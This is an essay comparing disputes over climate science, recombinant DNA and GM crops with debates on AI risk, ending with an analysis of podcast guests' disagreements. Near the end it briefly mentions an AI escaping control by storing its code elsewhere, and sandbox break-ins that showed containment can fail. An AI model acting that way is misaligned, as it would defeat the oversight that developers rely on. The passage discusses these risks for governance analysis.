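1. Did it produce new evidence? Mill and Longino valued criticism for exposing errors, which usually takes new data or a better analysis of old data.
2. Did it make uncertainty clearer? Officials who must risk one kind of error or another need to know which claims are doubtful and by how much.
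3. Were interests disclosed? Nearly everyone in a policy dispute has interests, so it is unreasonable to demand that people have none, but nobody can allow for an interest they do not know about.
4. Did it change decisions for reasons connected to the evidence? *On epistemically detrimental dissent* identifies skewed science and effective public dissemination as the two core causes of harm. Bad research that nobody acts on does much less damage.

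The questions apply to both sides, including the one that turns out to be right, and the answer to a question can be "partly". Someone still has to judge what counts as evidence, and some answers take years to appear.

### Disputes that improved climate science

Roy Spencer, then at NASA, and John Christy, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, reported in 1990 that satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere showed no obvious warming since 1979. This contradicted climate models and thermometers on the ground, and other researchers looked for the cause. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that the satellites were slowly losing height, which made the air appear cooler than it was. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that Christy and Spencer's correction for the time of day had the wrong sign. Christy and Spencer accepted both findings, and their warming trend rose. A 2006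 US government report that Christy co-wrote concluded that the large discrepancy had gone.

That dispute produced evidence and reduced uncertainty, although the original dissenters were largely wrong. But Biddle and Leuschner also mention Christy and Spencer's work among the studies that opponents used to attack Ben Santer, a lead author of the IPCC's 1995 report.

Dissent has also come from scientists who thought the official estimates were too low. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The IPCC left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because it did not trust the available models. Several scientists objected that this made the danger look smaller than it was, and some published estimates of up to two metres. The IPCC's 2013 report included an estimate for rapid ice flow, and its highest likely figure for 2100 was 0.98 metres. In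 this case dissent changed an official estimate for reasons connected to the evidence.

### Industry-funded doubt

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described a different kind of dissent in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). When research in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies paid for studies and publicity suggesting the question was still open. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway found that a small group of physicists took part in several such disputes. One was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, who had directed a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In 1984 he co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend Reagan's missile-defence plan, and the institute later attacked climate science. Oreskes and Conway think these men acted less for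 money than from a belief, formed in the Cold War, that regulation led to socialism.

Oil companies had a more direct interest. In a plan that reporters obtained in 1998, an American Petroleum Institute working group defined victory partly as ordinary citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. Exxon's own scientists had been projecting global warming since the late 1970s, and Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes showed in 2023 that most of those projections were accurate.

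The campaign did badly on the first three questions. It added little evidence, and it made a narrow uncertainty about how much the planet would warm look like uncertainty about whether people were warming it. Its sponsors often did not disclose their involvement.

Dissent's effect on decisions is harder to establish. Senator James Inhofe used McIntyre and McKitrick's first paper in 2003 to oppose a bill that would have capped emissions, and the Senate rejected it 55 to 43. Nobody has shown that the paper changed a vote. Six years earlier, the Senate had passed a resolution 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution concerned cost and fairness and did not dispute the science.

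*Merchants of certainty*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that cost was the main obstacle to climate action. Fossil fuels provided about 90% of the world's primary energy in 1990 and still provide 87%, and people who accept climate science in surveys are often unwilling to pay much to act on it. Comparing countries is one way to test this argument. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) describes climate contrarianism as mainly an English-speaking phenomenon. China's emissions more than tripled after 1990 without an organised campaign of denial. Between 1990 and 2022 the European Union cut its emissions by about a third while US emissions barely fell, though part of the European cut came from the collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries. Manufactured doubt probably lengthened the delay in the United States, but the delay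 would have been long without it.

### False balance and the 97 per cent

Journalists spread the doubt partly by following the professional rule of reporting both sides. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a random sample of 636 stories about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with its causes, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural variation alone explained the warming. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. Only 6% reported the human contribution alone, and 6% stressed doubts about it.

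Their count has two weaknesses. First, they also treated balanced reporting on what governments should do as a distortion. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses what the science says with what people ought to do about it. Second, they judged articles from different years by the same standard, although the science had changed. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, said that the warming so far could be largely natural, and the panel found a discernible human influence only in 1995. A balanced article about the cause of past warming was therefore reasonable in 1990 but misleading in 2000.

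The pattern has since changed. McAllister and colleagues, who included Maxwell Boykoff, examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 2,397 represented the science accurately, 150 gave false balance and 113 denied or minimised the human role. They noted that other scholars still cited the 2004 paper as proof of a continuing problem. They also cited a study of three American newspapers by Rachel Wetts, who found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage as those supporting it.

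Judging whether balance is false requires knowing what the experts think. John Cook and colleagues tried to find this out in 2013 by reading the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change. Of these, 7,930 took no position on whether humans cause global warming, 3,896 endorsed the idea, 78 rejected it and 40 expressed uncertainty. The widely cited 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. When Cook's team asked authors to rate their own papers, the result was again 97%.

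The economist Richard Tol criticised the sampling and the consistency of the ratings, and calculated a consensus of 91%. Cook's team replied that his method implied about 300 papers rejecting human causation that nobody could find. Tol himself agreed that the literature overwhelmingly supported human causation. David Legates and colleagues counted only abstracts stating that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950, and found 41. That count proves little, since researchers rarely use an abstract to state what their readers already accept. For the same reason, the 7,930 abstracts that took no position are hard to interpret.

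The geographer Mike Hulme, who accepts human-caused warming, objected that counting papers for and against hid the complexity of the issue and did not help with policy. The Conversation's *Forcing consensus is bad for science and society* similarly warns that "faux unanimity" hides dissent that matters to policy. The 97% consensus is about whether humans are warming the planet, not how bad the consequences will be or what governments should do.

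### Whether attacks led scientists to understate the danger

Opponents often accused climate scientists of exaggerating. In 2013, *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, reviewed comparisons of the IPCC's projections with what happened and found that the projections were usually about right or too low. For instance, the panel's 2001 report had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. The 1990 report, however, projected too much warming. Brysse and colleagues called the overall tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama".

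Attacks from outside may partly explain scientists' caution. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a severe ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was milder than they expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until it had a complete story. The ozone chemist Neil Harris told researchers that the vilification of Santer made later IPCC authors more cautious.

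But Brysse and colleagues gave less weight to the attacks as a cause than to the habits of science, in which people admire restraint and regard a false alarm as a worse mistake than a missed danger. The IPCC draws its authors from all over the world, while the fiercest attacks happened in the United States. Outside pressure reinforced the caution scientists already had.

Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence that climate scientists tend to understate their findings "weak tea". He said that some colleagues had made dramatic predictions without a good physical basis, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and that critics, himself included, had objected to the physics, not the drama. In a comment below the article, his fellow blogger Stefan Rahmstorf replied that such colleagues were exceptions and that scientists who take bold positions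 risk ridicule and public attack. The few comparisons of projections with outcomes overlap, so the evidence for understatement on sea level is much stronger than the evidence for a general bias. The evidence that attacks contribute to understatement comes mostly from interviews with scientists. If the effect is real, harmful dissent can make even the majority's own reports less accurate.

### Is doubting AI catastrophe like climate denial?

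Some warners compare people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe with climate deniers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, called a 2021 paper *AI Risk Denialism*. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, draws the parallel in a single sentence: scepticism about climate science delayed policy, and scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic. Field adds that undue alarmism could do harm as well. Field's comparison needs only the claim about delay, but the stronger charge of denial depends on three premises:

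1. Experts have settled that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe unless governments act.
2. Industry pays for much of the public doubt about this.
3. Delay would be very costly.

From these it would follow that governments should stop waiting for the doubters, and that journalists should stop giving them equal space.

The first premise is false, because Field's own respondents were divided over whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The comparison also treats unlike claims as alike. Climate scientists agree that humans have caused warming that they have already measured. A forecast of catastrophe from future AI is more like a forecast that the West Antarctic ice sheet will collapse quickly, about which climate scientists disagree without calling each other deniers. Some narrower claims about AI are settled, and someone who still says that models cannot produce new mathematics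 is closer to denial. People who warn of catastrophe can reply that governments should guard against serious dangers before scientists are certain, as they agreed to do for the environment at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. That is a good reason for precaution, but it applies equally if the doubters are honest and reasonable.

The second premise does not fit the best-known doubters. Gary Marcus attacks the AI industry and wants a pause, and Google dismissed Timnit Gebru. Yann LeCun has a commercial interest in the failure of large language models, but he has been open about founding his company to pursue the alternative. Unlike oil executives in the 1990s, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have publicly warned about their own industry's product. Gebru suspects these warnings are a commercial tactic, so the question about undisclosed interests also applies to people who warn about AI. Jacob Coxon, a former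 researcher, claims that executives tone down their fears for the press. If true, this would make the companies more like Exxon.

The third premise holds if a catastrophe is a real possibility. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, so the harm from a year's delay in cutting emissions is large but can be roughly calculated. AI capabilities have recently doubled every few months by METR's measure, and a loss of control might be irreversible, so a year could matter much more. But action also has downsides, including the loss of any lives that faster progress would have saved, as Rinehart points out. Climate policy involves the same kind of trade-off, but economists have decades of data for estimating both sides of it.

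The analogy fits some boosters better than capability sceptics. Investors and companies gain from fast development, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. This resembles Biddle and Leuschner's fourth condition. Boosters have also spent heavily to influence regulation. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political organisation that launched with more than $100 million to oppose a patchwork of state AI laws. Sceptics have no comparable fund, and many want stricter rules.

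But boosters do not deny that AI is powerful, and they rarely pay for research to cast doubt on a scientific finding. Their arguments are closer to what William Lamb and colleagues called "discourses of climate delay" in a 2020 paper that Field cites. People who use these arguments accept that the climate is changing but say that regulation would cost too much, that other countries would take advantage, or that new technology will solve the problem. Boosters' warnings about innovation and China are similar. Such arguments can be correct even when they are self-interested, so they need to be answered on their merits. *Asterisk*'s essay argues that climate activists have stretched the word "denier" to cover advocates of nuclear power and opponents of the Green New Deal, a package of climate and economic policies. If the word is used about AI, it could likewise be stretched to cover people who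 take the danger seriously but oppose a particular bill.

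## Scientists' own moratorium and public precaution: the case of biotechnology

Climate scientists mostly had to answer critics from outside their field, but in the early 1970s biologists themselves warned about the dangers of their own work, before it had harmed anyone. They stopped some experiments, wrote safety rules and relaxed the rules as they learned more. A generation later, European governments stopped approving crops made with the same techniques, and large-scale safety research did little to change their minds. People who hope AI researchers will restrain themselves usually cite the biologists of the 1970s.

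### How biologists came to halt their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to make recombinant DNA by joining bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to grow SV40 genes in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, fearing that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz, who already had doubts about genetic engineering, told him she would not go on (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg later held off too, because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

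By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, had made bacteria copy foreign genes, and other laboratories were eager to follow. Biologists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. He, Baltimore and the rest of his committee published their answer in *Science* in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

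The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would hold back some worthwhile science. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards. Cohen and Boyer both signed, although they had as much to lose from waiting as anyone. Many scientists protested, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that every laboratory observed the halt. Berg and Singer both helped to organise the halt, so they are not neutral witnesses.

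### Matching containment to risk

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the recombinant DNA experiments they had halted. Berg chose the guests. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructed the four days from tapes and interviews. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the halt without imposing detailed restrictions. On the third evening, lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it, including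 Watson and Cohen.

In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues proposed matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four grades of containment.

| Grade | Experiments it covered | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
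| Low | Most work with DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no sucking up liquids by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | Copying random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could create a severe danger to people or ecosystems | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, bacteria tested to confirm that they stay confined |

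The scientists ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. They also called the grades interim guesses that later evidence should raise or lower.

A clever part of the scheme was biological containment, which the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner promoted at the meeting. Researchers would use strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would be much less dangerous. This hardly limited research, because someone studying a gene does not need the bacterium that carries it to survive outside the laboratory.

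### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines' two containment scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, the kind of laboratory used for the deadliest known germs. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, on average, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

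The NIH could enforce the rules because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. Fredrickson, its director, preferred guidelines to a law partly because he could revise them quickly. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but they disagreed too much to pass one, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of the work at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents, most with no background in the subject, had studied it. The panel concluded that the work could go ahead with some extra precautions.

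Evidence on the hazards came in over the next few years. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in gut infections concluded that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also gave mice bacteria carrying the genes of a virus that readily infects mice, and the mice did not become infected. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the changes that followed. The NIH eased the rules in December 1978 and twice in 1980, and in 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, which about 80% of studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to go further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

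This dispute produced evidence, and policy followed the evidence in small, public steps. The timing fits that account, since Fredrickson reports no substantive relaxation before the end of 1978. But companies were racing to make insulin with the new methods in the same years, so commercial pressure could also explain the timing. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this pressure mattered, and that the specialists concentrated on epidemics and neglected other hazards, such as those to laboratory workers.

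Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that biologists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. They accepted that those who had seen no danger were right. Nobody could have known this in 1974, however, and finding out took a halt of about seven months and some years of inconvenient laboratory rules.

### What the organisers left off the agenda

The people who met at Asilomar discussed little besides laboratory accidents. On the third morning they received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, who argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Shobita Parthasarathy, quoted in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), argues that the narrow focus reinforced the idea that only scientific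 experts should guide the rules for controversial technologies. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' independence for a while but eventually breeds distrust.

The Asilomar participants did not discuss weapons or money, and both omissions look worse in hindsight. They apparently left out weapons because governments had just agreed a treaty banning biological ones. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme and that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved. As for money, Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' restraint would have looked like a way of getting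 rich quickly. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company in the field, in 1976. The following year, researchers at his university used a piece of bacterial DNA in their insulin work before the NIH had certified it. Yi takes this breach as a sign that the rules did not control the commercial race.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, replied that the problems of ethics and misuse that critics raised were still far off in 1975, while researchers were about to do the risky experiments, so a three-day meeting had to focus on those. He also thought the meeting worked only because the participants all wanted the research to continue and did not want outsiders to write the rules. He expected a similar meeting on embryo research or genetically modified food to end in acrimony, because people disagree about values on those topics and stand to gain or lose money.

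Berg is probably right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement. But that is a reason to hold a second discussion elsewhere with other people, which the scientists who ran the first one were not keen on. His reply is also weak on weapons, which were already a danger. A discussion at Asilomar would hardly have stopped a secret Soviet programme, though it might have led Western scientists to look for one sooner. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided against adding a ban on weapons work to its guidelines, reasoning that the treaty already covered it.

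### Modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops reached Europe at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Later that year shipments of American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not tell which they were eating.

The European Union approved its last GM crops of the decade in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until new rules on labelling and tracing were in place. The halt lasted until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals but did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

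Britain used the delay to run one of the largest ecological experiments ever done on farmland. Many of the crops on offer tolerated a powerful weedkiller, and the government's wildlife advisers worried that farmers would kill so many weeds that insects and birds would go hungry. Between 2000 and 2002, farmers divided more than 250 fields of beet, maize and oilseed rape in two. They grew a GM variety with its weedkiller on one half and an ordinary variety with their usual weed control on the other, as *The contribution of spatial mass effects to plant diversity in arable fields* describes. Researchers then counted living things on each half, including weed seeds, ground beetles, slugs and snails, according to *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, a later study that reused the data.

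The first results, in October 2003, differed by crop. GM beet and spring oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds than the ordinary varieties, while GM maize left more. The researchers attributed the differences to the weedkillers, not to the modified genes. The maize result was flawed because most farmers had sprayed the ordinary maize with atrazine or related chemicals, which the EU was about to ban. A reanalysis found that the ban would reduce the advantage of GM maize but not remove it. In March 2004 the government opposed growing the beet and the rape but accepted the maize under conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

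The British trials were a nearly ideal response to a dispute. Critics raised a specific worry, scientists tested it on a large enough scale to give an answer, and ministers decided crop by crop according to the results. But the trials did not cover whether the food was safe to eat and could not address who should control the seed supply, and protesters tore up some of the fields.

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen, reported that rats fed a GM maize, or given the weedkiller used with it in their water, developed more tumours and died earlier than others. He split 200 rats into groups of ten and used a strain that often develops tumours in old age anyway, so chance could easily explain the differences. He let journalists see the paper early only if they promised not to consult other scientists. European and French safety agencies rejected his conclusions,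 and the journal retracted the paper in November 2013 as inconclusive, though it found no fraud. Another journal republished it the next year. Documents released in a 2017 lawsuit showed that the editor who retracted the paper had agreed in 2012 to consult for Monsanto, which made the maize. The editor said he was not under contract at the time of the retraction and that the company had no part in it.

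Kenya banned imports of GM food two months after Séralini's paper appeared, partly because of it, and kept the ban for ten years. The paper also led the EU to fund a better two-year study of rats fed the same maize. That study found no harm, but its results arrived long after Kenya had imposed the ban.

### What people objected to

Evidence of safety did not end European opposition to GM crops, which suggests that fear of the food being poisonous was not the main objection. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Five years later the EU let its members ban growing GM crops for reasons other than risk, such as land use or farm policy, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory.

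Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues had already found a reason in a 2001 study of 55 discussion groups in five European countries. Participants asked why anyone needed genetically modified crops, who would profit, who had decided, and whether regulators could stand up to large companies, but they did not demand food with no risk. They remembered mad cow disease and judged the new assurances by how officials had behaved then. Their reasoning was much like that of the Cumbrian sheep farmers Wynne had studied earlier.

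Discussion groups can show how people reason but not how many reason that way. In a large EU survey in 2010, most respondents also doubted that GM food was safe for future generations. Distrust of regulators and doubts about safety are hard to separate, since someone who distrusts a regulator has little reason to believe its safety tests. The best evidence that toxicity was not the main issue is that countries that kept out GM food readily accepted medicines made with the same technology, a contrast Berg found paradoxical. Diabetics get an obvious benefit from insulin made by bacteria, but the first GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies and gave shoppers almost nothing.

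European policy therefore followed public opinion more than the evidence about harm. That is defensible when deciding who should control a food supply, because the question is political. It was less defensible when governments presented such choices as findings about risk, as several did with their national bans before 2015.

### Borrowing Asilomar's name

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre. They agreed on 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. More than a thousand researchers signed the principles, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, who study how societies govern new technologies, objected in *The Guardian* that a private gathering was no substitute for democratic debate.

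Biologists marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference there in February 2025, with AI among the topics. This time the organisers invited about 300 people, including artists, activists and Indigenous representatives. The participants produced 27 appeals, called "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the entreaties with the 1975 text. In 1975, scientists promised to limit their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. In the entreaties, participants ask other people to act, so there is no promise that a regulator could enforce.

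The criticism also applies to the 2017 principles, which set out what developers should do but did not commit any signatory to stopping anything. Cobb views the appeals more favorably, as a beginning. He is more pessimistic about AI because he thinks a technology can no longer be restricted much once large financial interests are involved.

### Whether AI could follow either course

Only a few laboratories could do the disputed experiments in 1975, as Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. The same is roughly true of frontier models, which few companies can afford to train. But most of the American laboratories depended on one funder that could punish them, and no single body has that power over AI companies in the United States and China. AI capabilities also spread quickly, and companies cannot recall a model once they have released it for anyone to download. The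 microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the American broadcaster NPR, for its report *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), that the tools of biology are also now cheap and widely available, which makes another Asilomar hard to imagine.

Containment also reduces the usefulness of AI more than that of bacteria. A crippled bacterium is as good for research as a healthy one, but an AI agent is useful because it can reach the internet, other software and people's files. Developers can test a model in a sealed environment, but they lose much of its value if they keep it there, and the break-ins of summer 2026 show that such environments can fail.

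Some AI hazards can be tested about as well as those of E. coli K-12. A company can find out whether a model can break into a server by letting it try on a closed network. But nobody can yet directly test the hardest question, whether people could control a superintelligence, because nobody has built one. Fredrickson describes a similar problem in 1975, when scientists had put off the experiments needed to find out whether that kind of research was dangerous. The NIH solved it by doing such experiments under its strictest containment. AI developers could test existing dangerous abilities the same way, but nobody knows whether the containment would hold against a system much cleverer than its testers.

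The comparison between biotechnology and AI is weakest on money. Recombinant DNA research had not yet made anyone a fortune in 1975, and even then a patent application nearly spoiled the Asilomar meeting. AI companies already have investors and customers, and their rivals would gain if they paused.

An agreement like Asilomar's is therefore more likely for a narrow line of research that has no commercial products yet. A group of biologists recently called for a halt to work on "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, which human immune systems might not recognise. Few laboratories could attempt this work and no company depends on it. Its hazards are harder to test than those of recombinant DNA, because a safe test would require making part of the microbe itself.

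The European dispute over genetically modified crops depended on different conditions. People distrusted the institutions vouching for the crops, gained little from them, and had governments willing to reject them. Someone who chooses to use a chatbot benefits directly and is more like a patient taking genetically engineered insulin. Someone whose job application a model rejects, or who lives beside a new data centre, is more like a European shopper facing those crops in 1996. If AI meets that kind of opposition, better safety tests will not settle it, because the objectors will be asking who decided and who benefits.

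## What the experts disagree about

A good measurement would settle some disagreements about AI, and only time would settle others. Testing can't settle a third kind, just as no safety test could settle who should control Europe's food supply. People who argue about AI often switch between these kinds of disagreement within a sentence, so it helps to sort them by what could settle them.

### Five kinds of disagreement

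*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzes arguments about AI risk by separating disagreements about what is true now, what will happen, what causes what, what words mean, and what is good.

| Kind | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | How much does AI already speed up research at Anthropic? | Measurement that outsiders can check |
| Forecast | Will AI outdo the best human researchers by 2028? | Waiting, or nearer events that the two sides predict differently |
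| Cause | Would well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones? | Experiments, and comparison with similar cases |
| Definition | Is intelligence a single quantity that can keep growing? | Agreeing on terms, or restating the claim without the disputed word |
| Value | How much risk of disaster is a faster cure for cancer worth? | Bargaining or voting |

Disputes about AI are often of a different kind than they first seem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and a reader who uses AI at work every day objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he also uses the models daily and has argued for a year and a half that their inability to learn as people do makes them less productive. Although the dispute seems to be about what AI can do now, the two roughly agree on that and differ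 over how long its faults will last.

Forecasts in turn depend on beliefs about causes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain why they looked for alternatives to METR's time horizon when predicting the automation of programming. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and people who disagree about whether the horizon will keep doubling at a faster and faster rate make very different forecasts from the same chart.

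The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that many people who warn about AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through people to machines. In his view, a mind is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He added that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

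That pattern makes "intelligence" a reasonable word for AI. Pinker's 2022 guess that larger models would keep making elementary mistakes has also held up poorly. But Alexander's evidence does not rebut the point about experiments. The dispute over the word stems from a disagreement about how much a system can achieve by thinking alone.

### Where podcast guests part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong, who work at business schools, wanted to know which kinds of disagreement matter most. They collected nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman interviews AI researchers, executives and others, often for two or three hours. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and made the final choice. The models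 also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed. This produced 1,943 conclusions.

The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic. This produced 9,182 pairs on existential risk, and the models classified 82% of them as contradictory. Within those pairs, the researchers looked for clashing premises. They called a clash a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled all the others.

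On existential risk, 40% of the roots of disagreement concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. Facts made up 39% of guests' premises, but guests seldom disputed them. On jobs, nearly half of the roots were forecasts, mostly about whether new work would replace the old as it has before. On AI companions, only a quarter of the opposing pairs really contradicted each other, and a third of the clashes were about values, such as whether comfort from a machine counts as human connection. However, there were only 65 opposing conclusions about companions, too few to show that values played an unusually large part.

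Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they compared the arguments with model-written summaries, not with the interviews. They also did not check the later step, in which the models identified and classified conflicts between premises. The percentages depend on that step, so they are better treated as a rough ranking than as measurements.

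### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who gave Fridman separate interviews in 2024, show what the method finds and misses. LeCun concluded that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks, and he dealt with three of them:

- **Rogue superintelligence.** It will arrive by small steps, so engineers can add safeguards along the way, as they made jet engines safe by refining them for decades. Nobody has much reason to give machines the urge to dominate that evolution gave social animals. Many groups will build AI, and good systems can fight bad ones.
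- **Biological weapons.** A language model adds little to what a library offers, and building a weapon takes practical skill that the model cannot supply.
- **Mass persuasion.** People will have AI assistants that block manipulative messages as spam filters do. Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and new methods spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and compared the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. A guarantee would require keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, while it rewrote itself and dealt with malicious people. Mathematical checks on software never give complete certainty. A program that changes itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, a failure that caused extinction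 would leave no chance to recover.

The models found seven disagreements between the two arguments and traced them to three underlying ones. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could repair the damage that rogue ones did, and whether the old pattern of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four disagreements, including whether better AI is easier or harder to control, all depend on the forecast of how fast capability will grow.

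Koçak and colleagues classify the dispute over countermeasures as one about present facts, which is doubtful. There is no record of a disaster that wiped out humanity, so LeCun and Yampolskiy are arguing about whether an analogy holds. Koçak and colleagues also overlook that LeCun is talking about risks that people can manage, while Yampolskiy is talking about safety that someone can guarantee forever. One person could consistently accept both conclusions, just as airlines manage the risk of crashes without guaranteeing that none will happen.

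Their views really conflict only because Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could leave no chance to recover. A 0.1% chance of failure each year adds up to nearly 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. So the two would also have to discuss how small a yearly risk people should accept, which is partly a question of values.

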